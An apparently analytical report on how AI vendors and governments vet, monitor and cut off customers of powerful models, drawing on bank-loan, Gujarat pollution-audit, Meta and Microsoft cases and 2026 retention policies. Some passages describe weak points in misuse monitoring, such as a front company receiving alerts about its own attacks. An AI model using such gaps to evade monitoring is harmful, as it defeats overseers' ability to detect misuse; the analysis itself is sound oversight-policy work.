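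The effect was about as large for customers who already had an account or loan with the bank as for new ones, and it did not depend on the loan officer's experience. The second approver was therefore still useful when the bank already had a relationship with the customer.

Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. If 50 of every 1,000 applicants would have defaulted, the risk managers would have had to catch 30 of them to halve the default rate while rejecting only 200 people. That is possible, but some of the improvement may have come from loan officers no longer forwarding weak applications to a sceptical reader. Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making someone a saint. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg says the advocate "doesn't know more" than the other side but has different incentives, and keeps the other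 side honest just by being present.

Like banks' compliance staff, the risk managers had a reason to reject too many applicants. The bank limited this through an informal commitment that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. An AI vendor could set its reviewers a similar target, but would have to drop it if many impostors started applying.

### When a second check is worth having

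In the earlier screening example, the account team's check passed 940.5 honest applicants and 3 misusers, so misusers made up 0.32% of the group, above the 0.2% cut-off. Suppose a reviewer examines everyone who passed and approves 95% of the honest applicants and a third of the misusers. That leaves 893.5 honest customers and 1 misuser, a share of about 0.11%. Approval is now worthwhile, with $89 million in benefits against $50 million in expected harm, but the vendor turns away another 47 honest applicants, or about 97 in all.

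This result holds only if the two checks err independently, and they won't if both rely on the same file. If some of the three misusers got past the account team because its file contains a forged document or a false assurance, and the reviewer believes it too, the reviewer will pass those misusers as well as a third of the others.

| Second check | Honest customers approved | Misusers approved | Misusers' share | Benefits minus expected harm |
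| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 940.5 | 3 | 0.32% | −$56 million |
| Independent of the first | 893.5 | 1 | 0.11% | +$39 million |
| Half the misusers have a false file that the reviewer believes | 893.5 | 2 | 0.22% | −$11 million |
| All of them do | 893.5 | 3 | 0.33% | −$61 million |

In the last row, the second check does more harm than good because it turns away 47 honest applicants and stops no misusers. The check at least breaks even only if no more than about 39% of the misusers who reach the reviewer fool the reviewer with a false file.

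Berg's risk managers also worked from the loan officer's file. Defaults still fell by half, probably because much of the bad news was already in the file. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, but nobody had budgeted for the work. The risk manager had a reason to notice this, while the loan officer had a reason to overlook it. A reviewer at an AI company could similarly notice that a firm's stated clients don't match its website. But having no stake in the sale would not help the reviewer detect a forged test report.

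A second check can also make the file less reliable. Berg cites research in which loan officers inflated their soft information in response to internal controls. In the study of loan officers who retried applications until the computer approved them, Berg and colleagues found that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. An account team's file may therefore be least reliable when a salesperson most needs the deal. This is another reason for reviewers to get some of their evidence directly from registers or clients.

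### Auditors in Gujarat

The firm under assessment often chooses and pays its outside assessor, so the assessor may not be more independent than a colleague. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the firm no longer chooses and pays its assessor.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plants in the study used private audit firms. On paper, these firms had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

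The market price of audits suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. The researchers inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

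- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

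Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

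False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants under the new system, where the plant no longer chose or paid its auditor and someone might repeat the auditor's readings. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

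About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the plant faced a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

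Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose abruptly when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checks the auditor's work, and re-checks do little if the auditor needs the same plant's business next year.

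The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300, using assumptions about pollution damage that may not fit Gujarat.

### What an AI vendor could copy

Random assignment of reviewers is the easiest practice to carry over to AI vendors. If a vendor assigns each application to a reviewer at random, neither the customer nor the account executive can pick a lenient one. The bank Berg studied instead paired each loan officer with one risk manager. Risk managers could then learn which officers to trust, but officers could also learn what would persuade their risk manager.

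A vendor can also easily keep an internal team's pay separate from sales by giving reviewers a fixed salary. This is harder to do for the outside bodies whose certificates vendors accept as evidence. Anthropic's criteria for its Red Team tier include security certificates and testing accreditations, and the firms that want these normally choose and pay the assessor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

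In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. A shared fund could instead pay the assessors of security firms, but vendors would have to agree on how to finance it.

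Re-checks work for facts because a second person can call the client again or ask the issuer whether a certificate is genuine. If a careless reviewer has accepted false documents in five files and the vendor re-checks a random 20% of all files, the chance of re-checking at least one of the five is 67%. With ten such files, it is 89%. The vendor could therefore discover a careless reviewer long before any customer misused the model.

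Internal audit is a natural choice for this review. Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence from inside a credit-rating agency, where the surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Auditors should re-check refusals as well as approvals, because if they re-check only approvals, reviewers will learn that refusing is safer.

No one has shown that any of this would reduce misuse. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney two weeks later, but nobody can measure a customer's intentions, so an accuracy bonus for reviewers would have to reward them for verifying documents correctly, which is only part of judging a customer. The plants also stayed where they were and answered to a regulator, whereas an impostor rejected by one vendor can apply to another under a new name.

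### Government approval of customers in 2026

Governments are the reviewers furthest from the sale. In June 2026, the US government began to influence which customers could use new AI models. An executive order that month provided for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described participation as voluntary.

According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not name the roughly 20 customers. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

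The government was taking over the choice of who could use a model at all, which vendors had previously made themselves, rather than adjusting safeguards. A CNBC report, republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), said Anthropic and OpenAI had often given major enterprise customers early access. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve companies' releases, which doesn't quite answer the claim about customers.

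Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, is closer to the subject because it relaxes safeguards. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It does not say which agency is involved, what the agency sees or who decides if the two disagree. Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators that they don't need this tier, so the government probably sees only a small share of the program's applicants.

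### The case for government review

A government has reason to count harm that a vendor would ignore, because it answers to many of the people who would suffer it.

A government reviewer may also know more than the vendor. Officials can ask a grid operator whether it really authorised a test, and can check an applicant against intelligence that no company has. They could notice when a customer rejected by one vendor applies to another. This advantage isn't automatic, though. BIS took seven years to list the alias that a Chinese military university was using to buy from Cadence.

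Some critics of the administration's approach still accept a role for government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the executive order for creating a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous. Such a benchmark could help decide which models need customer review, but not which customers to approve.

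These arguments are strongest for work that could cause enormous damage, such as attacks on power grids. Government review of every penetration-testing firm would be slow and expensive, and officials would know little about most of them.

### Objections

The June delay was short. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release by 8 July, 12 days after OpenAI announced the restriction. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Specialized Access has no target time and could take longer. In the meantime, an approved Red Team customer can keep working, except on tasks that require the higher tier.

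Lack of transparency is a more serious problem. The administration finalised its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies were also seeking "trusted partner" status, which gives them early access to new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the administration did not understand how that program worked.

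*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a framework that gave large companies an advantage because they had read it and open-source developers mostly had not. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish it. A customer with an account relationship has much the same advantage, since someone at the AI company can explain what the reviewer wants. An applicant to Anthropic's Red Team tier can at least read the list of evidence.

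Officials who earn nothing from a sale may still favour particular companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A writer at Transformer suspected that the action against Fable was part of a feud that began when Anthropic insisted on limits to military use of Claude. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis.

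None of this proves favouritism. The administration restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, so the feud with Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mythos went to a small group while Fable had been open to the public, which may explain why the administration let Mythos return while Fable stayed offline, even though Anthropic had presented Fable as the safer version. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was cautious or vindictive.

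Decisions made under the framework are harder to challenge because it is formally voluntary. The executive order says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed such a system without statutory authority. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If a vendor formally volunteers to exclude a customer, the customer may have no government decision to appeal.

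The government also buys AI. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were proposing ideas to keep getting federal contracts, and that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". A vendor that wants those contracts may find it hard to argue for a customer officials dislike.

Foreign customers have the least protection. The June directive excluded people by nationality, whatever evidence they could offer, and Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described GPT-5.6 as limited to a small set of US companies. There are reasons to treat foreign applicants differently, since US officials may find them harder to verify and export law already depends on the destination. But a hospital security team in Mumbai can't get past a nationality ban by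 presenting a better certificate, and US officials have little reason to count the benefit of protecting the hospital.

That team will probably look for another model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. If a foreign customer switches to an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, neither a US vendor nor the US government can see how it uses the model.

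## Monitoring, exemptions and withdrawal after approval

When a vendor approves a customer, it is predicting how the customer will behave, and it can test that prediction only by monitoring how the customer uses the model.

Suppose a vendor has approved 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1% chance of misuse, and its monitoring flags 80% of misusers and 1% of honest customers. It should expect about 10 misusers and about 108 flagged customers, 8 of them misusers. A flagged customer therefore has about a 7% chance of being a misuser, far above the 0.2% cut-off in the earlier example, while an unflagged customer's chance falls to about 0.02%. Suspending all 108 would be better than ignoring the flags, but it would cut off about 100 honest customers. Someone who can read the flagged conversations may be able to tell most of the honest customers from the misusers.

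### Controls after approval

Vendors can limit an arrangement to part of a customer's organisation. At OpenAI, an approved customer can choose a different retention setting for each project. Google asks a user with authority to bind the organisation to consent to its stricter monitoring terms once per project. Anthropic attaches its retention rule to the model. A workspace with access to one of its most capable models normally cannot have zero data retention, but the customer's other workspaces keep it. This stops an employee from moving sensitive work with those models into an unlogged workspace.

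Logging lets a vendor connect requests that look harmless on their own. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

When automated systems flag a conversation, a person may read it. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can read these conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Google's authorised employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. Google may suspend or end the customer's access if the customer doesn't fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

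OpenAI describes two options short of cutting off a customer who has zero data retention. It can make particular models ineligible for that arrangement and keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff generally cannot read. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. OpenAI notifies the customer in writing before doing either. Advance notice is fair to an honest customer, but it gives a dishonest one time to stop or move elsewhere.

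Renewal is the least developed of these controls. None of the four companies' retention documents gives a standard expiry date for exemptions. Yet if 5% of approved firms lose the staff or certificates that qualified them each year, about 14% will no longer qualify after three years.

### Customers who get less monitoring

A customer's contract with Google can determine how closely Google monitors it. Google Cloud distinguishes between customers on its standard online terms and customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, presumably larger ones that negotiate their own contracts. In November 2026, the rules were:

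| Models | Customers on the online terms | Customers with a master agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most Google models | Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and staff may read them | No prompt logging for abuse monitoring by default |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and staff may read flagged prompts | The same logging, but no human review by default |
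| "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and staff may read flagged prompts | The same |

Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) appears from its name to refuse less security work, so a customer with a master agreement can have both looser refusals and an exemption from human review. Google still runs automated checks on this model, including analysis of usage patterns and "shingles" (short overlapping fragments of text), and keeps the logs inside the customer's own environment.

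In the earlier example, 7% of flagged customers were misusers. If Google's staff can't read the flagged prompts, they must ask the customer for an explanation, suspend a customer who is probably honest, or do nothing. Suspending a large customer is expensive, so they will probably ask, and a dishonest customer will have an answer ready.

There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. A customer that negotiates its own contract is easier to identify and sue, and it may hold medical or legal records that outsiders shouldn't read. But a contract doesn't protect against stolen passwords.

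Google also made the exemption more dependent on the contract during 2026. In August, an earlier version of the Google Cloud rules let customers on the online terms apply through a form for an exemption from prompt logging. By November, Google no longer mentioned the form but kept the exemption for customers with a master agreement. A small clinic with confidential records, for example, apparently could no longer apply, even though a large retailer with no especially sensitive data kept an exemption it may never have requested.

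The Advanced AI rules are stricter because they apply regardless of the customer's contract. They cover Claude Mythos and Fable, recent Opus and Sonnet models used in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. However, some model providers allow zero data retention for approved projects, and Google tells customers to ask their account team about it.

At Microsoft, having an account team or belonging to an eligible program lets a customer request modified abuse monitoring but doesn't guarantee it. Google's exemption is automatic, so nobody has to consider whether a particular customer should have it.

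OpenAI also requires prior approval, and it directs customers who want to know whether they qualify to its sales team. In Japan, Canada and several other places outside the United States, customers that want OpenAI to store their data locally must first get approval for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. A firm that only wanted to keep its data in Canada is therefore also monitored less.

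### Anthropic's retention rule

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect on 9 June 2026 and covered even business customers who previously had zero data retention. The rule also applied to the models in other companies' products. When Fable 5 became available in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, GitHub (2026) told customers that the model required data retention, unlike the other Claude models there.

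Customers objected almost at once. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of Fable while its lawyers studied the rule. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

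Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that retention would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic still called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. The same month, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told investors that the retention rule had slowed Fable's adoption. He guessed that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options*.

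On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which customers hold the monitoring data. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic limits this temporary option to Fable, so it does not cover Mythos, contrary to Willing's headline. EFS entered public beta in late November.

The table compares the arrangements, along with OpenAI's alternative:

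| Arrangement | Where the content is | Checks on each request | Checks across stored requests | Who can read flagged content | Who gets the alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Yes | Approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, temporary zero retention | Nowhere after processing | Yes | No | Nobody, once it is gone | Not stated |
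| Anthropic, EFS | In the customer's cloud storage | Yes | Yes | The customer's staff | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | Yes | Yes | The customer's staff, who may share it with OpenAI | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity |

Under the temporary option, Anthropic kept its usage policy, the classifiers that check requests as they arrive, its enforcement systems, and the right to withdraw the option in response to misuse. Customers could use the option only for their own internal business applications, although Anthropic also let some makers of products built on Claude offer it to eligible business customers. For customers using the option, Anthropic gave up the analysis of stored requests, which it had introduced to catch attacks that its real-time classifiers miss.

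Under EFS, automated systems analyse a rolling window of stored traffic. When they find a worrying pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its own monitoring software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the underlying conversations.

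Alerting the customer should work well when a thief or a rogue employee misuses an honest customer's account. The customer wants to stop the misuse and knows which employee should have been working at 3 a.m. Alerts work badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A front company for a hacking group would receive the alert about its own attack, which might help it learn which patterns the monitoring detects.

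OpenAI's design handles this case better. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI gets a signal about the type of activity and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer, who can then appeal by sharing the relevant content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer and doesn't mention Anthropic receiving such a signal. Anthropic may receive one, since its enforcement systems continue to run, but customers and outsiders can't tell from the published description.

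#### A concession or a redesign?

The timing suggests that Anthropic traded a safeguard for revenue. It called retention essential in mid-August, OpenAI made a rival offer days later, and by 1 September eligible customers no longer had to accept retention. If Anthropic had cared only about safety, it could have kept the rule until EFS was ready. Instead, it gave up analysis across those customers' stored requests before it had a replacement.

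But Anthropic can't have designed EFS in the 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. It worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider globally important. Many accepted the need for monitoring but objected to another company holding their data, or to outsiders reading it. EFS meets those objections and keeps the automated analysis. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS.

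Each explanation probably fits a different decision. EFS looks like a genuine redesign, though one vulnerable to dishonest customers, while commercial pressure best explains the temporary exemption. The risk from that exemption may have been small if Anthropic chose careful customers, but it hasn't published its criteria. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can ask through a form. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the EFS form doesn't guarantee access, and refers customers with questions to their account team.

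It would help to know how much misuse Anthropic found among the exempt customers before and after EFS. If the new monitoring soon uncovered attacks that had begun in September or October, the temporary exemption was a harmful mistake. If it found none, that would be weaker evidence that the exemption was harmless, because EFS can't analyse conversations that nobody stored.

### Who cuts off a paying customer?

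None of the four companies' retention documents identifies the team that decides to suspend a customer, or says whether the account team takes part. Withdrawing approval puts more money at risk than refusing an applicant does, because the vendor already depends on the customer's revenue and account staff may get part of their pay from it.

The most detailed public evidence on how a technology company treats large customers who break its rules comes from advertising. In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation into Meta based on internal documents, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Reuters reported that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

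This comparison leaves out how many advertisements each account ran. An advertiser with a million advertisements and 500 strikes has a lower rate of violations than one with 100 advertisements and eight strikes. The figures also come from different documents, so the counting methods may differ. Even so, 500 strikes should have prompted someone to examine the account closely, whatever its size.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Under the earlier approval rule, that threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one in place. As an intermediate penalty, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more for their advertisements, which made fraud less profitable but also earned Meta more from each advertisement that still ran.

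A limit on lost revenue may have mattered more than either threshold. Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements it considered legally riskiest. If the limit had been binding, the team could have removed advertisements worth only about 4% of that amount, and less if it also blocked honest advertisers by mistake.

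Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. One of Reuters's figures may support him. Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns in 2025 that had brought in $67 million a month, and losing that much for two months would have used up nearly all of the $135 million. However, some of the removals may have come after June, and other advertisers may have bought the space.

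Stone also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and Meta's tests of the higher prices had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. In December, he said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year (Carrier Management, 2025). These figures suggest Meta was making progress, but they don't explain why large advertisers could collect so many strikes. Reuters's article includes no specific reply from Meta on that point.

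A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, described a team that Meta had set up to fight fraud by Chinese advertisers. In the second half of 2024, the team cut banned advertisements' share of Meta's revenue from China from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late 2024, the team was asked to "pause" its work because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone replied that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

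Meta also seems to have considered revenue before its enforcement staff acted. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported that when those staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams wouldn't object "given the revenue impact". An AI vendor would have the same problem if its safeguards team had to consult an account executive before suspending a customer.

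#### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli Ministry of Defense shows how long a withdrawal can take. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May 2025 that its first review had found no violation. The Guardian published its report on 6 August, and nine days later Microsoft opened a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled services to a unit within the ministry.

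The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before the withdrawal, within days of the August article, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The withdrawal probably made little difference to existing recordings, although it may have made new ones harder to collect and analyse.

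Microsoft's own business records contained evidence of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. An AI vendor that stores no prompts may still have billing records, login times and traffic volumes. These rarely reveal what a customer is doing, but they can help test a specific allegation.

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work in Israel. A company is more likely to act when it can withdraw part of a service without giving up the whole account. Smith did not say who made the decision or whether the staff responsible for the account had objected.

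An AI vendor could share this power by borrowing from export companies' compliance rules. Any safeguards reviewer could suspend an adjustment while leaving the customer's ordinary access in place, but only someone with no stake in the account could restore the adjustment. The account team could supply facts for the decision to restore it. An honest customer would lose some time, but a salesperson could not delay the suspension by asking to talk to the client again first.

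### Records that would let an outsider judge a gate

An outsider can't tell from a vendor's written procedure how it treats a large customer who breaks the rules. Four kinds of records would help:

| Record | What it could reveal | What could make it misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals and denials by account size | Whether larger customers get approval more easily | Larger customers may submit better evidence |
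| Overrides of reviewers' decisions | Whether managers or account staff change the result | Staff may drop a case before anyone has to overrule them |
| Misuse found among approved customers | Whether reviewers choose well | Less monitoring finds less misuse |
| Time from first warning to withdrawal | Whether the vendor acts more slowly against larger customers | The vendor may start the clock late or leave out unresolved cases |

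The vendor should publish separate approval rates for complete and incomplete applications, because overall rates can suggest favouritism towards customers with an account team even when there is none. Suppose reviewers ignore account status and approve 95% of complete applications and 50% of incomplete ones. If 90% of customers with an account team send complete applications and only 30% of the others do, the overall approval rates will be about 91% and 64%. The vendor should also count customers whom an eligibility rule prevents from applying.

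The record of overrides should cover refusals that became approvals, flags that a senior manager closed, and exemptions from logging that a reviewer had opposed. A low number isn't always reassuring, because enforcement staff who must check with the growth team before proposing a suspension may quietly drop difficult cases, leaving no override to record.

Counts of misuse depend heavily on logging. Imagine two groups of 1,000 approved customers, each with 10 misusers. The vendor finds eight in the group it logs but only two in the group with a zero data retention exemption. The exempt group would look four times as safe. Vendors should report results separately for each logging arrangement, along with the number of customers in each. They should also say how they learned of each case, since a vendor that mostly hears about misuse from journalists or victims has poor monitoring.

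Time to withdrawal can depend heavily on the starting date. Microsoft took 50 days counting from The Guardian's report, but 133 days counting from its own statement in May, which was itself a response to concerns from employees and the public. It would be better to count from the first internal flag or outside complaint, because the vendor can't choose that date afterwards. The figures must also include customers who still have access. Otherwise, a vendor that suspends two of its five flagged large customers in three days, and is still discussing the other three after six months, could report an average of three days.
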